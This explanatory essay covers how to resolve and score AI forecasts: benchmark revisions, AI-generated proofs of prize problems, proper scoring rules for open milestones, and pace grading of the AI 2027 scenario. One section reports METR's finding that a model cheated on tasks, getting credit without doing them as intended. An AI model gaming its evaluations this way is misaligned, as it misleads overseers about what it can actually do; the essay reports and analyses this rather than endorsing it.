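FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast the best score on it at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains FrontierMath, that score was 40.7%, almost exactly the median forecast. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A faulty problem can cause a grader to mark a correct solution wrong, so the same model may score differently on the corrected version.

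The forecasts for 2025 should keep their original resolution, because people predicted a score on the test as it then existed, including its errors. If someone reruns the 2025 models on the corrected problems, the evaluator should record that result as an alternative, because it bears on the slightly different question of whether the forecasters were right about mathematical ability. Forecasts made before June 2026 with later deadlines are harder to resolve. If a forecast specifies only "FrontierMath", either version of the test is a fair reading, and the evaluator should give both results.

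Scores can also shift because a different organisation runs the test. The survey's starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's evaluation of its own model, o3, but the final score came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. The gain over the year was therefore 17 points measured from OpenAI's starting score, or 22 points measured from Epoch AI's.

The survey's question on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was even less stable. The test's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live web data. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI revised the year's best score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast had been 60%, so the revision doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

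Another question, from the AI Digest, asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to track such risks, and the question ended without a yes or no. Arguably the answer was "no", since OpenAI never raised the level.

Voiding a question is fair only if the reason for voiding it is unrelated to the answer. If companies tended to delete risk categories that were close to crossing a threshold, most of the voided questions would have been heading towards "yes", and the remaining ones would make risks appear to have risen more slowly than they did. Nothing in the survey suggests that OpenAI did this. Still, a company should not be able to cancel a question by editing its own policy, so the question's author should name a fallback in advance, such as the verdict of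 an outside panel.

### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026 METR reported that the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated are counted as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they are counted as successes. Cheating here means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

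A forecaster who predicted a horizon of at least 24 hours by mid-2026 was wrong if cheating runs count as failures, but right if they are left out or count as successes. If the forecast was about the length of task that a system *completes*, the lowest figure fits best, because a model that cheats hasn't completed the task. But that figure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs doesn't fully fix this, because a model may cheat more often on tasks it cannot do. The highest figure credits the model with work it did not do, so it is hard to defend as a measure of ability. Most forecasts are best graded against 11.3 hours, with 71 hours as an alternative. METR said its June figures were not robust.

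### Proofs that arrive before acceptance

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated solution to another, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. An evaluator would have called the problem solved that day if they relied on the headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but would have waited if they relied on IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, because nobody had independently verified the proof.

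OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. People must still confirm that the code expresses the right problem. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match OpenAI's written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, but a different one from the paper's. A ruling of "solved" should therefore cite the code.

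OpenAI's next claim covers half of a prize problem about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. The prize requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and a proof that it predicts no massless particles. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the first part on 10 November, and the second remains open. The answer to a question about whether AI has solved the problem is therefore still no.

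The best-checked case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

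In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks found no errors, but his attempt at a human-readable version still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians therefore have good reason to believe the result before they understand it. Alpöge and a colleague also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November but had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026).

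The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute considers a prize only after a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a full human-readable account by early December. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president told the BBC "We haven't decided" about the prize. A forecast that depends on the prize therefore can't resolve as "yes" before December 2028.

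Other forecasts resolve differently on the same facts. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof resolves that forecast as "yes" in the ordinary sense of "solve". But a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (2024), requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. The Riemann result meets neither condition, because Alpöge chose the approach and no journal has published the proof.

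### The resolution log

An evaluator can keep such disputes manageable by writing a log entry for every prediction. The entry should contain the exact wording, with an archived copy, and the dates of the forecast, the deadline and the ruling. It should also identify the source for the outcome and the version of the measure used. For AI benchmarks, the version includes the model's tools, its computing budget and the method of marking. Costa wants forecasters to report all three because each can change a score. The entry should also give the main ruling, any defensible alternative, and the score under each.

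Here are the main fields for two of the questions above, scored by squared error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Field | Persuasion risk | Millennium problems |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will OpenAI raise its persuasion risk level from medium to high? | Will anyone solve another Millennium problem? |
| Deadline | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Forecast | 40% | 10% |
| Instrument | OpenAI's 2023 risk framework | Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis |
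| Source for the outcome | OpenAI's removal of the category, April 2025 | Lean and Mathlib communities' certification, 21 November 2026 |
| Main ruling | Void | Yes |
| Score under the main ruling | None | 0.81 |
| Alternative ruling | No, because OpenAI never raised the level | No, because the Clay institute has not accepted the proof |
| Score under the alternative | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters' error on the Millennium question is 81 times as large under one ruling as under the other. Before comparing forecasters, an evaluator should recompute their total scores under the alternative rulings. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should say which disputed ruling it depends on.

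## Scoring probabilities and dates, including events that have not happened

The squared errors in those log entries are Brier scores, the usual measure for yes/no questions. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*,

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

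Squaring the distance between the forecast and the outcome makes the rule proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance, and the evaluator measures the plain distance instead. If she states 60%, her expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she claims to be certain the event will happen, it falls to 0.40, so she scores better by exaggerating. With squared distance, stating 60% gives her the lower expected score, 0.24 compared with 0.40 for claiming certainty.

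The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are again better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The two rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes.

| Probability given to an event that happens | Brier score | Log score |
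|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a slightly worse Brier score than one who gave it 10%, but a log score three times as bad. For a list of yes/no questions about AI, the Brier score is usually safer, because one wrong or disputed ruling can't change the total by more than 1. The log score is better when people disagree about small probabilities, such as whether a milestone had a 1% or a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

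### Scoring a range of dates

Many forecasters publish a range, such as an 80% range with a 10% chance that the event comes before it and a 10% chance that it comes after. The interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing it:

interval score = width + (2/*α*) × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Here *α* is the probability left outside the range, which is 0.2 for an 80% range, so each year the outcome falls outside adds as much to the penalty as ten years of extra width. For a 98% range, it adds as much as a hundred, so forecasters who claim near-certainty are penalized heavily for a miss.

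In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a width of 3.25 years. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, a width of 43.3 years. If the milestone arrives in January 2029, each forecaster's score is the width of his range, and lower scores are better. If it arrives in April 2033, three years after Kokotajlo's range ends, his score rises to 3.25 + 10 × 3 = 33.25, which is still better than Lifland's. Lifland would score better only if it arrived after about April 2034.

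This result depends on measuring in calendar years. An evaluator could instead use the logarithm of the waiting time, so that going from one year to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. Lifland's range is 13 times as wide as Kokotajlo's in years but less than twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. The interval score is proper on both scales. The logarithmic scale seems fairer for dates that run from months to decades, but the evaluator should choose the scale before anyone knows the outcome.

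### Scoring a full distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for forecasters who publish a whole curve. At every date, the evaluator asks how much probability the forecaster gave to the event having happened by then, compares it with the truth (0 before the event, 1 afterwards), and squares the gap. Adding up the squared gaps over time gives the score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − *o*(*s*))² d*s*

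where *F*(*s*) is the forecaster's cumulative probability at date *s*, and *o*(*s*) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. This is the Brier score for "will it have happened by this date?", summed over all dates. The result is in years. For a forecaster who named one date with certainty, it is simply the number of years by which she was wrong.

Take two forecasters, A and B, who both expect an exponential waiting time, meaning that the event is equally likely to arrive in any month if it has not arrived already. A's median is 2 years and B's is 8. For an exponential forecast with rate *λ* = ln 2 / median, the formula becomes

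CRPS = *t* − 3/(2*λ*) + 2e^(−*λt*)/*λ*

If the event happens at year 3, A scores 3 − 4.33 + 2.04 = 0.71 years. B scores 3.49 years, almost entirely because he gave so much probability to dates long after year 3.

The CRPS penalizes overconfidence less than the log score does, because it gives credit for near misses. A forecaster who is certain of 2027 receives a CRPS penalty of one year if the event happens in 2028 and ten years if it happens in 2037. Her log score penalty is infinite in both cases. The CRPS is therefore a reasonable choice for events that have already happened, if being off by one year is much better than being off by ten.

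### When the event has not happened

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censoring, supplies the standard way to score an open milestone. Written as a reward, so that higher is better, a forecaster earns

- ln *f*(*t*) if the event happened at time *t*, where *f*(*t*) is the density, or height, of her probability curve at that date
- ln *S*(*c*) if it has not happened by the evaluation date *c*, where *S*(*c*) is the probability she gave to "later than *c*"

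After two years without the event, A's probability for "later than now" is 2^(−2/2) = 0.50 and B's is 2^(−2/8) = 0.84. The outcome so far is therefore about 1.7 times (0.84/0.50) as likely under B's forecast as under A's.

Then the event happens at year 3. A's density is 0.347 × 0.354 = 0.123 per year and B's is 0.0866 × 0.771 = 0.067, so A is now ahead by a factor of 1.8. The evaluator should not multiply this by the earlier 1.7, because the density at year 3 already includes the chance of getting through the first two years without the event. The ratio has moved from 1.7 in B's favour to 1.8 in A's, a change of a factor of about 3.

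B's forecast of 8 years was reasonable, since he thought there was a 23% chance that the event would come within three. A would have scored better if the event had come at any time before about year 5.3, and B would have scored better if it had come later. We can use a single milestone only to judge which of two curves fits it better.

Forecasters' scores diverge slowly while a milestone remains unmet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when three groups expected an AI model to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2026, and an evaluator fits an exponential distribution to each median, the groups would have given that outcome probabilities of roughly 81%, 90% and 96% respectively.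 The public's probability would be only 1.2 times the superforecasters'. The exponential probably overstates even this gap, because task lengths grow gradually and few forecasters would think the milestone as likely to arrive in the first month as in any other.

Evaluators often have to draw such curves themselves, because few people publish a full one. Three large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning the answers into one distribution requires fitting a curve to each response and then combining the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The log score depends on the height of the curve at a single date, so it can change noticeably with the curve's shape. Trying two or three shapes shows whether the forecasters'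 ranking depends on that choice.

### Why the open milestones have to count

It's tempting to score only the milestones that have occurred, since those have dates. But this favours short timelines even when they are wrong.

In a hypothetical case, forecasters A and B predict when each of 100 independent milestones will occur, and the true median waiting time for each is 8 years. B's forecasts are exactly right, while A gives a median of 2 years for every milestone. After two years, about 16 milestones have occurred. At every date in those two years, A's probability density is between 2.4 and 4 times as high as B's, so A scores better on all 16. An evaluator who scored only those 16 would wrongly rank A above B.

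The other 84 milestones each favour B by a factor of 1.7. Using natural log scores, A gains about 18 points on the milestones that occurred and B gains about 44 on those that did not, so B wins easily over all 100.

Under events-only scoring, a forecaster would get the best expected score by claiming that every milestone was certain to arrive within the two years, because she would put no probability on later dates. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on evaluating forecasts of extreme events, explains that, in general, a proper score becomes improper if the evaluator uses it only when certain outcomes occur. Forecasters then have a reason to put too much probability on those outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that someone who expects to be evaluated only if a crisis occurs can exaggerate the chance of a crisis at no risk, since nobody checks the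 forecast otherwise.

*Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's prominent 2023 assessment of AI researchers' forecasts, has this problem. The 2022 survey asked researchers about 32 milestones, such as beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. Alexander counted nine that had arrived before the researchers' median date and none that had arrived late. But the earliest median was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. Even if the medians had been perfectly calibrated, the 2023 count would have included only early arrivals.

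Alexander has better evidence that the 2022 answers were poor. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones that arrived less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had happened before the survey, including a poker milestone that AI reached in 2019 but the researchers expected in 2027. His judges ruled that ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, though the median forecasts for them were four to ten years. The fair way to include this evidence is to remove the milestones reached before the survey, since answers about them weren't forecasts, and score all the others, including those not yet reached.

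### Which censored scores remain proper

A scoring rule that is proper when all outcomes are known may not be proper when some are missing. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, defines a rule as proper only if the true distribution gets the best expected score under any pattern of censoring.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proves that the censored log score is strictly proper under fairly mild conditions, meaning that no other forecast does as well on average as the true distribution. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same result under a different definition. It also shows that the ordinary log score is not proper if the evaluator scores every case as though the event had happened on the last day of observation.

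They also find an exception, where the censored log score can favour a forecaster who gives too little probability to "very late or never". A widely used censored Brier score has a similar fault. In their derivation, the fault arises because cases that reach the end of observation without an event drop out of the average. An evaluator of AI forecasts can avoid this by recording an evaluation date for every open milestone and counting the milestone as "later than" that date.

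A fixed evaluation date makes most other rules usable too. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, start from a simple principle, which is to censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome and then apply the ordinary score. If the evaluation date is fixed in advance, the result is proper up to that date. For each of the scores above, this means:

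- The Brier score needs no change for a question like "by the end of 2026?" if the evaluation comes later, because the answer is known.
- For the interval score, the evaluator moves every later date back to the evaluation date, including the ends of the range. If Automated Coder has not arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo's range runs from January 2027 to January 2029 and scores 2.0, while Lifland's starts in June 2027 and scores 1.6. Lifland no longer pays for the decades after 2029.
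- For the CRPS, the evaluator stops adding up squared gaps at the evaluation date, whether or not the event has happened.

An earlier version of the censored CRPS stops at the evaluation date only if the event has not happened. Zobolas and colleagues show that this version is improper. With the evaluation date fixed at year 4, B's score includes a large penalty for the probability he put on later dates if the event comes at year 3, but not if nothing happens by year 4. By falsely reporting that all his later probability fell just after year 4, he could cut his score from 3.49 to 0.60 if the event came at year 3, and his score would be no worse if it did not come by year 4.

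| What the evaluator knows | Log score | CRPS of A (years) | CRPS of B (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing by year 2 | Favours B by 1.7 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Event at year 3, evaluation fixed at year 4 | Favours A by 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Event at year 3, no evaluation date | Favours A by 1.8 | 0.71 | 3.49 |

The CRPS slightly favours B if the evaluation is fixed at year 4 and strongly favours A if there is no cut-off. Both versions are proper, but they measure different things, and proper rules can rank forecasts differently on a single event. Once an event has happened, its log score no longer depends on the evaluation date. This is a good reason to use the log score as the main score, and the CRPS as a check, for milestones that may stay open for years.

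Evaluators should also avoid using the forecast they are judging to fill in missing dates. Some scores do this by weighting each open case according to the forecaster's own curve. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues where the true distribution was known, several of these scores ranked it below wrong forecasts, and in one setting three of them ranked it last of five forecasts. The true distribution always ranked first when the adjustment did not depend on the forecast.

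No rule can score the part of a curve that lies beyond the evaluation date. All these results also assume that observation doesn't end for reasons connected with the event itself. Ending observation on a fixed calendar date meets this assumption, but ending it at a deliberate slowdown may not. An evaluator might treat the August 2026 forecasts, which assume that nobody slows AI development, as censored on the day a serious pause begins. But companies are more likely to pause when their systems are becoming dangerously capable, which is also when the milestone is more likely to be close. A pause would then disproportionately cut short the cases in which short timelines were about to come true, which would bias the score towards long ones. Jonkers and colleagues note that evaluators generally can't determine the size of such a bias from the observed outcomes alone.

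### The 2016 survey, scored in 2023

Grace's 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers produced one of the few long-running sets of AI milestone forecasts with a published score. It covered the same 32 milestones as the 2022 survey. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

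Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a lab to turn a feasible task into a public result, so he used the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. The survey rarely gave a probability for that point, so he used the last one stated before it. For example, if the median answers gave 10% at 3 years and 50% at 10 years, he used 10%. He also used 10% for the four milestones whose 10% dates had not yet come.

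Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while the researchers had expected about nine, and he calculated an average Brier score of 0.19. Readers then persuaded him to change two verdicts. He decided that AI had not beaten the best players at the strategy game StarCraft, and that it could explain its moves in computer games. His revised post (Levermore 2023) reports a score of 0.21.

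All of that change came from the second verdict. The researchers had given StarCraft 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. They had given the explanation milestone 10%, so reversing that verdict raised its score from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average of the 32 scores by 0.025. The average is just as sensitive to other disputed verdicts. Alexander's grading of the 2016 milestones agrees with Levermore's revised verdicts except on high-school history essays, which Alexander counts as achieved. His verdicts would raise the average to 0.24.

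Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too early or too late overall by multiplying or dividing all their dates by a common factor and scoring them again. In the revised post, multiplying by 1.5 worsens the score from 0.21 to 0.26, and dividing by 1.5 worsens it to 0.29. Applying his rounding rule to the dates he lists reproduces the 0.21 but gives about 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The researchers' original dates still score best, but by a smaller margin, and this comparison does not show whether that margin could be due to chance.

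Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well, but their score is not impressive. A forecaster who gave each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance, the share that had in fact happened, would have scored almost the same. About 70% of the total error comes from six milestones that had already happened and to which his method assigned a 10% chance each.

Levermore lists several weaknesses in his own assessment. He could count only what labs had made public, and a task may be feasible without anyone trying it, which probably explains the Angry Birds result. His verdicts were partly subjective, and his 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. Only eight milestones had a stated probability of 50% or more, too few to say much about calibration. The survey's wording also affected the forecasts. When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of an AI-written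 top-forty song, researchers said ten years, but when asked for the chance within ten years, they gave a median answer of 27.5%. Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast such milestones well also forecast distant ones well.

He also worried that rounding down had penalised the researchers unfairly, but the rounding seems to have made little difference. If the evaluator instead interpolates linearly between the stated probabilities, the score is 0.22. The researchers gain on the milestones that happened and lose about as much on those that didn't.

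Alexander counted six milestones in the same 2016 forecasts as too early and six as too late, and took this as a sign that the researchers did not tend to predict too early or too late. This count has a milder form of the bias in his 2022 count, because many of the median dates were 2026, and by 2023 those milestones could have arrived early but not late.

These two gradings from 2023 appear to be the most recent for the full list, but they are now out of date. In 2023, only eight of the 32 median dates had passed, even with Levermore's one-year allowance. By late 2026, ten years after the survey, 28 had passed. The four remaining milestones include producing theorems fit for top mathematics journals, which the researchers gave a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within fifty. The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 arguably meet that standard, and if a new grader agrees, the 10%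 forecast will score 0.81.

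## Scoring a single scenario by its pace

Levermore could score the 2016 survey because the researchers had attached probabilities to their dates. *AI 2027* has dates and values but no probabilities, so its authors grade it by a pace ratio, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario described. A ratio of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long as in the scenario.

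Lifland and Kokotajlo check whether events are roughly following the scenario's path before they estimate a speed. A pace ratio makes sense only if they are. If AI research had stalled while robots transformed farming, it would mean little to say that *AI 2027* was running at 40% speed.

### From dated values to one ratio

The calculation has four steps:

1. List every dated value in the scenario, with the value at publication as the starting point.
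2. Record the actual value at the same date, measured in the same way.
3. Convert each gap between prediction and outcome into a ratio.
4. Combine the ratios into one figure.

The third step is harder than it looks, because there are two natural ways to do it:

pace by value = (actual − start) / (predicted − start)

pace by time = time the scenario took to reach the actual value / time it really took

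Suppose a company has $1 billion in annual revenue when a scenario is published. The scenario predicts that revenue will double every six months, reaching $16 billion after two years, but actual revenue reaches only $4 billion. The pace by value is 0.2, because the company gained $3 billion of the predicted $15 billion. The pace by time is 0.5, because the company took two years to reach a level the scenario predicted after one. The value method also gives 0.5 if the evaluator counts doublings, since revenue doubled twice instead of the predicted four times. An evaluator who plans to use the ratio to predict dates should choose a scale on which the scenario's path is close to a straight line, because the two methods then agree.

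SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, has no obvious scale for measuring progress. *AI 2027* started from 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The pace was 0.19 in percentage points (2.5/13), 0.16 on the logit scale, and 0.15 using the logarithm of the share of problems failed. Dividing 74.5 by 85 gives a much higher 0.88, but that ratio doesn't measure pace, since it would have been 0.85 with no progress at all.

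The number of attempts models get at each problem affects the pace more than the choice of scale does. Before *AI 2027* came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about 62% with one attempt per problem and 70.3% when it could make several and submit the best. The scenario's 72% is close to the second figure, while 74.5% is in line with what the best models of mid-2025 scored with one attempt. The pace is about 0.54 if single-attempt scores are used throughout. It is about 0.67 if multiple-attempt scores are used instead, because Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 80.2% that way.

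The grading date also affects the measured pace. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%. On a straight line from 72% to 85%, the scenario would have reached 81% about two months after publication if "mid-2025" means the end of June, or about three and a half months after if it means the end of August. Actual progress took up to nine months to reach 81%, so the pace by time was at least 0.23 on the June reading and at least 0.38 on the August reading.

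On each of these measures, the score rose more slowly than in the story. Respondents to the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated the rise, predicting a score of 88% by the end of the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's post defines the pace ratio but gives no formula for it. One of their grades suggests that they sometimes measured pace by time. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The scenario puts AI company valuations at $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. The rise therefore took two to three months in the scenario and about six in reality, which gives a pace of 0.33 to 0.5. Their grade was 0.44. The value method works badly for valuations, which move in jumps when a company sells shares. If OpenAI had not been revalued by the end of June, its pace by value on that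 date would have been zero.

### The grades for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The grades behind that figure vary widely.

| Indicator | *AI 2027* | Actual | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| 80% time horizon | Path from the group's April 2025 model | Slightly ahead of that path | 1.04 |
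| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| AI's speedup of software research | Group's estimate at publication | Group's later, lower estimate | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Growth close to the story's | Mostly on pace |

The size of the largest training run may be the exception on computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies reveal so little. The 0.17 for research speedup is low mostly because the group started from too high a value, so it doesn't mean the speedup grew at a sixth of the predicted rate.

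To combine such different grades into one number, the evaluator must decide how to weight them. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. If the evaluator first combines the predictions within each category and then combines the categories, the result is between 58% and 66%, depending on whether each step uses means or medians.

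The weights matter a lot. If the seven compute predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight would have to average 0.53 to give an overall mean of 0.75. Giving compute a fifth of the weight instead of nearly half would then lower the overall mean to about 0.62.

Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories because they are less unsure about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI systems will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, since seven predictions about data centres and chips largely repeat the same information. But fixing the weights before calculating any ratios is better, because the choice of weights here moves the result from 58% to 84%.

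The score also depends on whether you average the paces or the time taken relative to the prediction. The group's grades for revenue and valuation averaged 0.80. Valuation's pace was 0.44, which implies about 1.16 for revenue. At those paces, valuation took 2.27 times as long as predicted and revenue took 0.86 times as long. The average of those two times is 1.57, which corresponds to a pace of 0.64. Averaging the times makes more sense for predicting dates, but a single prediction with almost no progress can then dominate the result. The median is less sensitive to such extremes.

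### Faster in 2026, on a different list

Over the summer of 2026 the group raised its estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which indicators they included and how they averaged them.

Part of the rise may come from changes to the list of predictions. The graders removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one, which had done poorly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly done well. They also left out a prediction about the computing budget of China's leading AI company because they had too little data. Finally, they began to grade the speedups from internal and public AI systems separately.

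An evaluator can reasonably retire predictions whose dates have passed, but then the February and August figures measure different things. To tell how much of the change is real, the evaluator should also grade the old list with the new data and report that result next to the new list's.

### From pace to dates

Dividing a scenario's time to a milestone by the pace ratio shows when the milestone would arrive at that pace. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, which means December 2027.

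| Pace | Full automation of coding (January 2027 in the story) | Superintelligence (December 2027 in the story) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The results fit the dates the group published. In February it converted a pace of 65% into a period from late 2027 to mid-2029, and in August it converted 75% into mid-2027 and 60% into early 2028 for automated coding. The choice of average alone shifts the date for automated coding by 11 months, from May 2027 with the highest February figure (84%) to April 2028 with the lowest (58%).

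Lifland and Kokotajlo did not accept the February dates as they stood, because they expected the computing power used for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. A pace measured while both were growing quickly would then be too high for the years ahead. For example, if the pace stayed at 0.65 until January 2027 and then fell to 0.5, automated coding would arrive in March 2028 rather than December 2027.

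They estimated the effect with their own model of AI progress. They first set the model so that, if compute and labour kept growing at the same rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence fell on the unadjusted dates. They then restored the expected slowdown in that growth, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The adjustment's accuracy depends on how well the model describes AI research. The adjustment also leaves out AI's help in designing better hardware, which would make the period end earlier. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said only that a pace of 65% implied automated coding in 2028.

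### Objections to the grading

An obvious worry is that the group is grading its own work. It chose the indicators, judged the outcomes and chose which average to use. For research speedup, it supplied both the prediction and the outcome, since nobody can observe that quantity directly.

There is little sign that AI Futures Project graded itself generously in February, when its headline figure was near the bottom of the results it reported. In replies to readers, the group said that the treatment of research speedup had arguably led it to grade the scenario "unfairly harshly". *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put progress about one month behind the scenario. Six months after publication, that is a pace of about 0.83, whereas a pace of 0.65 would have put progress about two months behind. The outside assessment used a SWE-bench Verified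 score of over 80% instead of 74.5%.

But a forecaster may care about more than looking accurate. The group also uses the pace ratio as evidence for its current timelines, and in August Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding one month earlier because of it. An evaluator with no timeline to defend should repeat the grading using the same list.

Converting a ratio into a date also assumes a constant pace, but the pace appears to rise in the group's own figures. At 0.65, the world would have covered about 5.9 months of the story by the end of 2025. At 0.75, it would have covered about 12.4 months by mid-August 2026. That is 6.5 months of the story in seven and a half months, a pace of 0.87. If that pace continued, automated coding would arrive in June 2027 instead of August. Some of this apparent acceleration may again come from the changed list.

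Predicting the last part of the scenario this way is even riskier. In *AI 2027*, progress becomes much faster in 2027 because AI systems take over AI research, and the events of 2025 provide very little evidence of how large that effect will be. Kokotajlo evidently did not expect one ratio to apply throughout, since in February his median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about a year, while the adjusted pace calculation gave two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether this stage would begin in 2027.

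The time-horizon grade has a different problem, because the group's original graph contained an error. The pace was 0.66 against the published curve and 1.04 against a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Taken alone, a pace of 1.04 would put automated coding in December 2026, and a pace of 0.66 would put it about a year later. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that using their newer model in April 2025 would have given a pace between the two.

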